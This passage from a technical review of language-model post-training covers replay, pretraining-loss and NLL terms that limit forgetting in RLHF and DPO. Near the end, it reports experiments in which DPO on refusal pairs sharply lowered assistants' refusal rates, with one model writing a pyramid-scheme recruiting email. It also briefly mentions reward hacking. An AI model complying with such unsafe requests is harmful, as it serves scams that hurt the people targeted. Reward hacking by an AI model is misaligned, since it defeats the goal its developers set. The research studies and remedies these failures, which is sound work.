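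Wang and colleagues explain the difference between such penalties and replay with a simplified, single-layer model. In that model, each token becomes associated with the answers that follow it in training, in proportion to their frequency. If new text makes up a share α of the training data, the association that a token s settles on is

$$\Pr(x_s) = \frac{1-\alpha}{|O_s^{\text{old}}|}\sum_{o\in O_s^{\text{old}}} x_o \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{|O_s^{\text{new}}|}\sum_{o\in O_s^{\text{new}}} x_o$$

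where the two sets contain the old and new answers that occur with the token. Suppose that the old biographies link the surname "Mowdy" equally often to Kentucky and Ohio, and that the new ones link it only to Texas. Without replay, α is 1 and the surname ends up pointing entirely to Texas. With 10% old text, the shares are 5%, 5% and 90%. The old answers survive, and the other parts of the name can help the model choose between them. A weight penalty does not change these frequencies, so in this analysis it mainly changes how fast the model reaches them.

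The researchers conclude from this that even 10% replay retains a substantial amount of old knowledge. Their scores were less encouraging for generated replay, in which the model writes the old text before the new training begins. The best method had the model continue informative snippets of the new text.

| Share of generated replay | First token correct | Complete fact correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 30% |
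| 33% | 55% | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 22% | 7% |

Even the 22% overstates what the model knows, because some first tokens are evidently easy to guess without knowing the person. In a separate experiment, models that saw only one biography of each person could complete just 3% of the facts in a new sentence, yet they got 15% of the first tokens right. Freezing the lower half of the network during the new training considerably raised the scores with 10% replay, to 45% and 22%. Stored original text should preserve more facts than generated text, since generated text leaves out any facts the model fails to produce.

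Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which biographies to store for replay. One kept a single biography of every person, and the other kept two biographies of half the people. The amount of text was about the same, but forgetting was noticeably lower when everyone was included. InstructGPT's pretraining passages covered only a small part of what GPT-3 had read, so facts missing from those passages were in a similar position to the people with no biography in the replay.

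Preference training without replay may also erase much less than these experiments suggest, which would leave the term less to protect. The fictional people share names, so learning a new biography interferes directly with associations learned from old ones. In RLHF, training on customers' requests for slogans and stories adds few new facts and need not overwrite old ones.

### Lost facts and changed answers

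A model that gets a question wrong after preference training may still retain the fact but answer in a way that receives no credit on the test. This probably lowered some of InstructGPT's reading scores.

*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) shows how much more some test scores can fall than others. The researchers used supervised training to teach three assistant models, each with around 4 billion parameters, new facts from technical documents or recent biomedical articles, with 9,600 short-answer questions for each subject. The models' average scores fell by 45 points on a test of following instructions, 28 on mathematics, 36 on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 31 on programming, but by only 0.4 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

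Much of what looked like lost ability was a change in how the trained models replied. The first four tests require a written answer, and the models had become terse. Their median reply on the instruction test shrank from 190 words to 20, and one model, told to write a letter asking a friend to vote, produced a single sentence. On the reasoning tasks, the share of replies from which the scoring program could not extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%. MMLU did not require the models to write anything, because Shi and colleagues compared the probabilities they gave to the four options.

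This makes it plausible that RLHF also changes answers more than it erases facts, but the evidence is indirect. Shi and colleagues used supervised training on short answers, whereas assistants trained on human preferences often learn to write longer ones. MMLU is also a lenient test of memory. A model that can no longer name the sea the Danube flows into may still pick the Black Sea from a list of four, so a stable MMLU score does not rule out a loss of recall.

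Replay did not improve the MMLU scores in these experiments. When the researchers mixed in the original model's own answers to general instructions, the average drop in score across the five tests shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4, but the drop on MMLU was 1.3 points with replay and 0.4 without. Replay restored the way the models answered but had no measurable benefit for the knowledge MMLU measures, which had hardly changed without it.

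One variant lowered MMLU scores by 5.3 points on average. It used an ordinary next-token loss on the answers supplied with the instruction dataset instead of the model's own answers. Scores for SmolLM3, one of the three models, fell by 18.2 points in one subject area and 12.3 in the other. A next-token loss on unfamiliar text can therefore damage the knowledge it is meant to protect. The risk was probably smaller for InstructGPT, because its passages came from GPT-3's own training data.

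Exam scores did fall sharply in the law experiment by Wang and colleagues, but the result is harder to interpret. After training on a billion tokens of legal text, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 22% on the MMLU subjects outside law, no better than guessing. With generated replay, it scored 40%. The model had to write its answers, with five examples in the prompt. Without replay, it may have forgotten the material or stopped answering multiple-choice questions properly, and replay could have helped with either.

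### Rewarding factual accuracy directly

Developers can also make accuracy a criterion in the preference data, so that training favours the answer with fewer errors. Unlike the pretraining term, the resulting reward can distinguish a common myth from the truth. However, the improvement may not extend beyond the kinds of question in the training data.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tested this on two Llama assistants with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They had each model write several biographies of the same famous person and measured the percentage of individual claims in each biography that a knowledge source supported. They paired the biographies, treated the one with the higher percentage in each pair as preferred, and trained on roughly 2,700 pairs. They compared five training methods, including DPO.

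For the 8B model, four of the five methods made new biographies more accurate. Accuracy barely improved on open-ended questions about other topics, and it fell on questions with a false premise and on short factual questions, such as which languages the actress Mila Kunis spoke as a child. The short questions test closed-book recall, so training a model to write more accurate biographies generally made it slightly worse at recalling facts. The largest drop the researchers report on any unfamiliar test is 8.5%.

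The way the biographies were scored may be part of the reason. A biography with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 75%, while one with only five claims, all supported, scores 100%. A model can therefore raise its score by leaving out claims it is unsure of, which does not help it answer a direct question.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor results on other topics to training having changed the model's answers there too little, rather than having distorted them. They checked whether each token in the trained model's answers ranked lower in the original model's predictions for the same context. Such shifts were about three times as common in biographies, the training topic, as in answers on other topics. This explains the lack of improvement better than it explains the losses in accuracy, and they made the comparison on open-ended questions, where accuracy had not fallen.

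To fix this, they added preferences about single facts. They split the biographies into individual claims and repeatedly asked the model whether each was true. When it answered a question correctly only some of the time, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. Adding about 2,000 of these pairs to the original ones improved performance by an average of 3.45% across the familiar and unfamiliar tests. The method concentrates on facts that the model gets right inconsistently, and so trains it to use what it has already learned more reliably. It doesn't teach the model new facts or use pretraining text, so the experiment doesn't test whether a pretraining term would have prevented the losses on short questions.

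### The missing experiment

A direct test of the claim would measure closed-book recall before RLHF, after PPO alone and after PPO-ptx, with both runs starting from the same model and using the same prompts and learning rate. To make the result easier to interpret, a developer could include fictional biographies in pretraining, like those Wang and colleagues used, and then include biographies of only half the people in the passages for the pretraining term.

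If the term protects facts by repeating them, PPO-ptx should recall facts better than PPO about the people in those passages, but not about anyone else. If it protects facts by keeping shared weights close to their old values, PPO-ptx should also recall facts better about people who aren't in the passages. The second result would matter more for a model like InstructGPT, because its pretraining passages could repeat only a small part of what it had learned.

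The developer would need to score each question in at least two ways, by the answer the model writes and by the probability it gives to the correct answer among plausible alternatives. If only the first score fell, that would suggest a change in how the model answers rather than in what it knows. The developer could check this by briefly training the model on unrelated questions in the test's format and then asking again, since this training would restore a habit of answering but would not supply missing facts. Recording how often the model declines to answer would separate forgetting from caution, which the truthful score on TruthfulQA does not do.

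The effect could be small, so the test would need many questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points around 50% accuracy, a developer would need about 9,800 questions per model if the two sets of answers are independent. Using the same questions for both models would reduce that number. The developer would also need several training runs of each method with different random seeds, because adding questions would not show how much the results vary between runs.

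The questions should also cover both ordinary facts and common misconceptions, with a count of how often the pretraining text is right about each. If the explanation for the TruthfulQA results is correct, the term would raise accuracy where most of the text is right and lower it where most of the text is wrong.

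## What text the term is computed on

A next-token loss pulls a model's predictions towards the frequencies in the text developers compute it on, so their choice of text determines what the pretraining term can protect. OpenAI used passages from GPT-3's own pretraining data, most of which came from the web. Later developers have tried hand-picked samples and text the model generated. The strongest evidence for using the model's own text comes from supervised fine-tuning, so it may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning.

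### Pretraining text

Alibaba trained its first Qwen assistants with PPO and a pretraining loss term, which the *Qwen Technical Report* calls a "pretrained gradient". The Qwen team considered it essential to use much more pretraining data than PPO data. Most of the text in each InstructGPT update was also pretraining text.

Song and colleagues' puzzle experiments kept the loss on pretraining text almost level with a far smaller share of that text than the Qwen team used. The two results may not conflict, because the Qwen team wanted to protect benchmark scores, which can fall while the loss on ordinary text barely changes. The team gives no figures for the effect, so it is unclear how much data would have been enough.

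Qwen's results also differ from OpenAI's on the KL penalty. The Qwen team found the penalty enough to preserve performance on common sense and reading comprehension, but limits this finding to the reward model it used. The difference may also be due to the prompts. Qwen used about 6,600 tags to balance the prompts for its reward model, and if its PPO prompts were as varied, its KL penalty would have covered many more tasks than OpenAI's did.

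The main advantage of pretraining text is its breadth. A developer doesn't have to list the abilities worth keeping, because a random sample of the original data covers most of the common ones. But this breadth also leaves very little text about any one subject in each update. Along with the skills, the model also relearns errors that are common in the text.

Computing the term on pretraining text also does little to preserve what the model learned after pretraining. Web pages rarely contain a user's request followed by an assistant's answer, or the long trial and error that current models write out before answering a mathematics problem. Models learn much of this during SFT, and developers have had more reason to preserve it as that stage has grown.

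### Hand-picked samples

Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, on mathematics, logic puzzles, programming, safety and other tasks together. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an added "PTX loss", a name that recalls PPO-ptx, computed on high-quality samples that the developers selected by hand. They wanted to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in reinforcement learning.

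The report does not specify whether these samples are plain passages or prompts with answers. If they are prompts with answers, the loss is closer to continued SFT than to InstructGPT's pretraining term, despite the name.

The PTX loss probably has more to do in Kimi K2 than the pretraining term had in InstructGPT, because of how the rest of the objective limits drift. For each problem x, the policy writes K answers, and training minimises

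$$E_{x}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the K answers, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote them, and τ controls how far the policy may move. An answer's contribution is zero when its log-probability has changed by $(r-\bar r)/\tau$. If τ were 1, an answer scoring 0.5 above the mean would ideally become $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times as likely.

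InstructGPT's KL penalty compares the policy with a frozen model, so it measures all the drift since the start of reinforcement learning. Kimi K2's formula compares the policy with the version that generated the latest answers. That comparison resets to the updated policy after each round, so the same answer can become more likely again. In the published description, only the PTX loss ties the model to something fixed.

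Kimi K2's developers report that the PTX loss substantially improved performance across a broader range of domains, but they don't give its coefficient, the size of the dataset or scores from a run without it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the loss contributed to Kimi K2's 31.0% accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of closed-book recall.

Choosing the text can keep the term from pulling the model back towards common misconceptions. If a curator removes the passages that recommend coughing during a heart attack, for example, the same loss pushes the model away from the myth.

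The drawback of choosing the samples is that someone has to anticipate what the model might lose. If the samples include no French, the loss protects the model's French only indirectly, through weights the model uses for both French and the samples. A small dataset also repeats quickly. If each of InstructGPT's 4,000 or so updates had used 64 samples from a set of 10,000, the model would have seen every sample about 26 times. It could then memorise the samples and keep a low loss on them even while the ability they were meant to protect declined.

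### The model's own correct answers

When a program can check the model's answers, developers can compute the term on the correct ones, so no one has to curate the text. *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, added an NLL term on answers the model had just got right. Su and Pan's team credits a similar idea to Yue and colleagues (2025).

They began with Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it on 1.5 million worked solutions written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the policy wrote eight answers to each problem. Their method needs no value function, because an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average of the eight, divided by their standard deviation. They used no KL penalty. With the added term, the loss to minimise is

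$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\phi)-\frac{\alpha}{\sum_{j\in C}T_j}\sum_{j\in C}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j}\log\pi_\phi(y_{j,t}\mid x_j,y_{j,<t})$$

where C is the set of correct answers in the batch, $T_j$ is the length of answer j in tokens, and α is the weight of the term. The formula in the paper lacks the logarithm, but Su and colleagues call it a language-model loss, so this is probably a misprint.

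The value of α was chosen by training models on mathematics for 100 steps and testing them on AIME, an American school competition. Scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.51 | 64.62 |
| α = 0 | 78.13 | 68.02 |
| α = 0.05 | 77.81 | 69.48 |
| α = 0.1 | 79.37 | 70.42 |
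| α = 0.2 | 78.44 | 69.58 |

Su and colleagues chose 0.1, which scored 1.2 points higher than reinforcement learning alone on one exam and 2.4 points higher on the other. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each score is based on 960 attempts. The standard error of the difference between two runs could be as large as two points, so the term may help a little, but this test can't establish that it does.

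They suggest that the term makes better use of correct answers and keeps the policy's outputs within a reasonable distribution. They believe it also reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. The ablation does not test these explanations, and it covers only mathematics.

The gradient of the term shows what kind of anchor it can be. Let $P_\phi(x)$ be the probability that the policy solves problem x, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the correct answers. Differentiating its logarithm gives

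$$\nabla_\phi\log P_\phi(x)=E_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y\text{ is correct}\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average direction in which the NLL term pushes the policy on that problem, ignoring the effects of answer length and small policy changes between sampling and updating. The term therefore raises the success rate on the training problems, as the reward already does.

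When the policy solves a problem in all eight attempts, each answer's reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the reinforcement-learning loss provides no training signal. The NLL term still raises the probability of those answers, which can help the model keep solving problems it has already mastered.

None of this protects French, because in the earlier two-weight model an NLL term on the rewarded answer raises a and b equally, just as the reward does. With β at 0.5 and the term's weight at 0.1, performance on the rewarded task settles at 90% instead of 88%, and performance on the old task falls to 71% instead of 73%.

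Song and colleagues' method also raised the likelihood of the model's correct answers, but the loss on pretraining text still rose unless they mixed some of that text in.

Training on a model's own answers changes it less than training on other people's solutions. One experiment in *RL's Razor* used supervised training on answers from a model that had gone through reinforcement learning, and the resulting model showed the same tradeoff between learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning. The tradeoff depended on the distribution the model learned, and answers to which the model already assigns high probability require little change. *Retaining by Doing* uses a simplified model to show that this advantage depends on the starting policy. SFT can forget less than reinforcement learning if that policy has a single mode, but it forgets more if there are several.

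An NLL term on the model's own correct answers can improve performance on the rewarded task with less drift than a term on solutions from other sources. To preserve other abilities, a developer still needs to include text that exercises them.

### Text from a frozen copy

Developers can also generate that text by sampling from a frozen copy of the model before the new training, as long as they do not restrict the samples to the new task. Marek and colleagues first tried this in supervised training with a tiny model of 2 million parameters. The model learned, one task at a time, to add three-digit numbers, reverse their digits, sort them, and add them modulo 1,000. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. Training on these examples prevented any forgetting of the earlier tasks, on which accuracy otherwise collapsed.

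Arithmetic is an easy case because the generated examples look exactly like the original training data. But the method also worked on ordinary language when Marek and colleagues tested it on the 205-million-parameter model. They weighted the loss on old text by 10 and the loss on mathematics by 1, and the model still learned the mathematics.

A weight this large is safer when the term is computed on the model's own text than on web text, because training on web text would change the model even before it had forgotten anything.

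Assistants pose an extra difficulty because developers usually train them only on the answers in a conversation, not the requests, so they may be unable to generate realistic prompts. A developer would also struggle to write enough prompts to cover everything the model was trained on. Marek and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text. The model produced the kinds of documents found in pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

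In the Verilog experiment, a KL penalty prevented forgetting about as well on these documents as on substitute text. A plain next-token loss had backfired on the substitute text, so a team that wants to use that loss but has only the model's weights has good reason to let the model write the old text itself.

The evidence for assistants is narrow because all three tests of forgetting were multiple-choice. They could not show whether the model still answered requests the way it had before, and computing the term on documents sampled without a request may do little to preserve that behavior.

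Text sampled from a model can also miss its rare abilities. If the model writes about a subject in one out of a million documents, a sample of 100,000 documents has about a 90% chance of containing nothing on it. Even a KL penalty can't compare predictions on a subject that is missing from the sample.

The effect also depends on which frozen copy generates the text. Suppose the pretrained model repeats the myth about coughing 70% of the time, and SFT has reduced this to 10%. Training on text sampled from the pretrained model would push the rate back towards 70%, while training on answers sampled from the SFT model would keep it near 10%. Developers can therefore use self-generated text to preserve what a model learned after pretraining, but this also preserves that model's mistakes.

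### Anchoring an instruction during reinforcement learning

There is less evidence from reinforcement learning, but one example shows the benefit of choosing text for a specific ability. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a method for training agents in which the same model also does some jobs, such as revising its own proposed actions, only by following written instructions. The method never trains the model on those jobs. As training on the main task continued, the model became worse at following the instructions, and the score eventually fell to zero in every run.

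The researchers then added two KL penalties that compared the model's outputs on those jobs with the initial model's. These are reverse KL penalties, like InstructGPT's, but the researchers computed them on the instructions the model was at risk of forgetting. The penalties prevented the collapse and allowed training to run longer.

The longer training did not significantly improve final performance. In their main experiments, the researchers stopped before forgetting became noticeable. If a developer can get a good model by stopping early, a term that prevents later forgetting may have little practical value.

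### A mixture for a large assistant

Developers who fine-tune a finished assistant can train it on a mix of its own answers and the data its makers used. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes doing this with Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model, whose training data is public. The aim was to improve the model's use of a computer terminal, teach it Welsh and make it more familiar with British culture. The training was supervised and used an ordinary next-token loss on the assistant's side of each conversation.

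| Part of the mixture | Samples | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal sessions | 30,000 | 595.9 |
| Welsh translations and chat | 57,500 | 45.7 |
| British culture and the model's identity | 3,410 | 1.6 |
| Replay: Nemotron's answers to chat prompts | 8,200 | 13.3 |
| Replay: Nemotron's long reasoning | 2,060 | 3.3 |
| Replay: Nemotron's original instruction data | 15,000 | 52.0 |

Nemotron can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, so Drayson collected both kinds of answers to preserve this ability. Random web text would have been unlikely to preserve it, because the model learned it after pretraining.

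The three replay sets make up 22% of the samples but only 10% of the tokens. Training used sequences of 2,048 tokens, while the average terminal session has about 20,000. If the code cut long samples off at the limit, replay made up closer to 30% of the tokens used in training. A replay percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer specifies whether it counts samples, all tokens, or the tokens left after truncation.

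After training, the model's score rose from 43.6% to 52.7% on a set of terminal tasks and from 56.0% to 61.3% on a Welsh knowledge test. It also kept its older skills. Its score went from 93.6% to 94.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On IFBench, a test of following several instructions at once, it rose from 37.4% to 41.8% without reasoning and from 69.7% to 73.8% with reasoning.

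These scores compare the finished model with the original, so they don't isolate the effect of replay. Drayson trained for a single pass with a low learning rate, using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. These choices alone may have limited the forgetting. The rise on IFBench could also come from further training on instruction following, since the largest replay set consists of that kind of data. None of the benchmarks tests factual recall in English.

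### When old text helps the new task

Replaying old text takes training steps away from the new task, which developers normally accept as a drawback. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also improve performance on the new task.

The main experiments used models with 150 million parameters, pretrained on general web text and then fine-tuned on 4 million tokens from one of three sources. The total stayed at 4 billion tokens, so any web text added during fine-tuning reduced the amount used in pretraining. For the comparison without this replayed text, the learning rate and the number of passes over the new data were tuned separately.

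They measured the benefit of replay as data efficiency. They trained models on different amounts of new data and fitted a curve that predicts the loss from the amount of data. They then used the curve to find how much new data ordinary fine-tuning would have needed to match the loss they got with replay.

| New data | Gain in data efficiency | 4 million tokens with replay are worth |
|---|---|---|
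| Flan (following instructions) | 1.87× | 7.5 million |
| FineMath (mathematics) | 1.49× | 6.0 million |
| StarCoder (programming) | 1.09× | 4.4 million |

These gains come from the paper's main text. The caption of its opening figure lists the 1.87 gain under FineMath instead, so the order of the first two is uncertain.

Kotha and Liang suggest that replay helps because it slightly reduces an instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning and may keep the model from overfitting to a small, noisy dataset. The benefit depended on how unfamiliar the new data was. When they moved three-quarters of the programming data into pretraining, replay during the final stage no longer helped.

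Text that only approximates the earlier training data can also help larger models. Adding general instruction data while training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites raised its accuracy by up to 4.5% from a baseline of 32.9%. General web text improved a related model's answers to Basque questions by up to 2%.

The Basque result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Verilog experiment, where a next-token loss on substitute web text did harm. Kotha and Liang measured only the new task, while Marek and colleagues saw the harm in the model's older knowledge. The same text could improve a model's Basque while making it worse at something else.

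The benefit seems unlikely to extend to reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's experiments, reward fell as γ rose, and pretraining text lowered performance on the puzzles in most of Song and colleagues' comparisons. The Kimi K2 developers report better generalisation with their PTX loss but give no figures. The overfitting explanation also fits reinforcement learning less well, because the policy keeps writing new answers instead of training repeatedly on a small fixed set. Some overfitting remains possible, however, because the prompts do repeat, about eight times each in InstructGPT.

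## Likelihood terms in direct preference optimisation

Several groups that train with DPO also add an NLL term, but they compute it on the preferred answers because DPO can make those answers less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that DPO made some assistants much more willing to comply with unsafe requests. Adding an NLL term prevented this, although training on a small selection of the answer pairs worked better.

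### A loss that depends on a difference

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. They took the formula given earlier for the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty, with a separate constant Z(x) for each prompt, and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer. As in RLHF, the difference between two answers' rewards gives the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Write $y^+$ for the preferred answer, $y^-$ for the rejected one, and Δ for the log-ratio, which is how much an answer's log-probability differs from its value under the reference model. DPO minimises the average of

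$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta^+-\Delta^-)\big),\qquad \Delta^{\pm}=\log\pi_\phi(y^{\pm}\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\pm}\mid x)$$

The cancellation makes DPO practical, because computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. But it also means the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so lowering both by 10 leaves it unchanged.

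The following example uses β = 0.1, the value that both Razin and colleagues and the Llama 3 developers used for DPO. Training starts from the reference model.

| | Log-probability of preferred answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −22 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both answers fall | −25 | −40 | 13 | 0.241 |
| Only the rejected answer falls | −20 | −40 | 18 | 0.153 |

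In the case where both probabilities fall, the preferred answer becomes about 148 times less likely, yet the DPO loss drops by almost two-thirds. The loss would have dropped further if the preferred answer had kept its probability, so that answer's decline does not help to reduce the loss. The decline happens because the same weights produce both answers, and an update that makes the rejected answer less likely can also make the preferred one less likely.

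### How large the NLL term has to be

With an NLL term of weight α, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\phi(y^+\mid x)$$

Lowering the preferred answer's log-probability from −20 to −25 now adds 5α to the loss. The DPO part of the loss falls by 0.452, so lowering both answers' log-probabilities no longer reduces the total loss when α exceeds 0.452 / 5, or about 0.09. If the code averages the NLL over tokens and the preferred answer has 50 of them, the threshold rises to about 4.5. As with γ, the value of α is hard to interpret without knowing how the code computes the loss.

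The threshold of 0.09 compares only the start and end of one move. For training on a single pair in very small steps, Razin and colleagues derive how fast the preferred answer's log-probability changes. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and let m be Δ⁺ − Δ⁻. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\phi(y^+\mid x)=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\big(\|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\big)+\alpha\,\|g^+\|^2$$

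Without the NLL term, the preferred answer loses probability whenever $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be longer. Suppose $\|g^+\|^2$ is 1 and $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ is 1.8. At the start, when m is zero, DPO lowers the preferred answer's log-probability at a rate of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, so any α above 0.04 makes it rise instead. DPO pushes less hard on pairs it already separates well, so if the gradients had not changed, an α of 0.017 would be enough by the time m reaches 13.

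### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely. Razin and colleagues, who coined the term "likelihood displacement", call it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A long answer has many acceptable paraphrases, so its exact wording can become far less likely without harming the user.

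The experiments tested which answers gain probability by training a model to prefer one single-token reply to another. Each run used 100 training steps and one prompt, which asked the model whether it would make a certain statement. The figures below are the largest falls in probability during training, averaged over runs.

| Model | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Probability of preferred reply | Replies that gained |
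|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | forms of "sure", also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | forms of "no", also "Yes" |

Training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" could thus make it say "Yes", but in OLMo-1B the reversal was brief. After five steps "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average, but by step 25 the largest gains were all in forms of "no", with one lower-case form gaining 0.90. The first row is also less alarming than it looks, because a model that replaces "Yes" with "yes" gives the same answer.

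Razin and colleagues attribute the reversals to how a model scores tokens. The model represents the prompt as a vector, and each token's score is the dot product of that vector with the token's own vector. Suppose that "No" has the vector (3, 1), "Never" has (3, 2) and "Yes" has (−3, 0). DPO moves the prompt's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0, −1). Adding this to the prompt's vector changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by 0. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both. The two negative words share most of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes the negation.

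DPO also adjusts the tokens' vectors, which pushes up the probability of "No". Razin and colleagues prove that if only the token vectors changed and the prompt's vector stayed fixed, training on one pair could never lower the probability of a preferred single-token reply. In their analysis, displacement therefore depends on changes to the model's internal representation of the text.

### A score for similar pairs

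For longer answers, the model computes such a vector, called a hidden embedding, at every position. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the preferred answer and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\text{CHES}=H^+\!\cdot H^--\|H^+\|^2$$

The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. If $H^+$ is (3, 1) and $H^-$ is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If $H^-$ is (−1, 3) instead, the score is 0 − 10 = −10.

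They tested the score on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, by training models on groups of 512 pairs from five score levels. Without exception, groups with higher scores showed larger falls in the log-probability of preferred answers. In the groups with low scores, the preferred answers became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Pal and colleagues had earlier suggested that pairs with a small edit distance cause it.

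The CHES score partly measures length. If the rejected answer in the example were twice as long as the preferred one and its embeddings pointed the same way, $H^-$ would be (6, 2) and the score would be 10. In the highest-scoring UltraFeedback pairs, the rejected answer tends to be longer. Razin and colleagues therefore normalised the score by the answers' lengths when they used it to filter data.

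### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

Likelihood displacement did the most damage when assistants were trained to refuse unsafe requests. The training set contained 85% of 435 prompts taken from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to every prompt. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two.

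One pass of DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. With about 370 training prompts in batches of 32, this took around 12 updates. Llama had written two slightly different refusals when asked to draft an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

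Both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, so most pairs resembled "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

They then tried three remedies: adding an NLL term on the preferred answers, training on "gold" pairs in which people had labelled one answer a refusal and the other not, and keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The table gives the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability on the training data.

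| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an NLL term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The NLL term reversed the displacement and prevented the fall in refusals. Filtering left most of the displacement in place, especially in Gemma, yet it raised refusal rates more than the NLL term did. A fall in the preferred answers' probability is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself. In the filtered data, the rejected answer was usually harmful, so most of the probability lost by the preferred refusal likely went to other refusals.

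The NLL term may also have been less effective because some of the preferred answers were bad. When both answers to a prompt were harmful, the one that the reward model scored higher still counted as preferred, and the NLL term made it more likely, just as it would a good answer. Filtering removed most such pairs.

The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to the NLL term. Razin and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and chose the one that gave the highest refusal rate in training. For Gemma the best was 1, the largest they tried, so a larger one might have worked better. With IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss, the best weight for both models was 1,000, again the largest they tried. The filtered set also had only about 18 pairs, fewer than one batch, so filtering reduced the amount of training as well as changing the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar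 results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following, and they do not claim that it usually has such effects. They expect displacement to do more harm in mathematics, where few answers are correct, so almost any shift away from a correct one leads to an error. In 2024, Pang and colleagues added an NLL term to DPO for reasoning tasks. Their method repeatedly generates new answers and trains on pairs of them. Klear-Reasoner's term on correct answers applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning.

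### An argument for the NLL term

Liu and colleagues defended the term on theoretical grounds in their 2024 paper on a method called RPO. The paper's title describes the SFT loss as "implicitly an adversarial regularizer". They were concerned that many rewards can fit the same comparisons, and that some overrate answers nobody compared.

A short derivation shows how pessimism about the reward can produce an NLL term. Suppose that a developer prefers, among rewards that fit the comparisons well, one under which the best policy improves as little as possible on the preferred answers. Under a reward r, the best achievable value of the expected reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z(x). By the formula for the implied reward, the preferred answers have an average reward of $\beta\,E[\Delta^+]+\beta\,E[\log Z(x)]$. The average improvement is therefore

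$$E[\beta\log Z(x)]-\big(\beta\,E[\Delta^+]+\beta\,E[\log Z(x)]\big)=-\beta\,E[\Delta^+]$$

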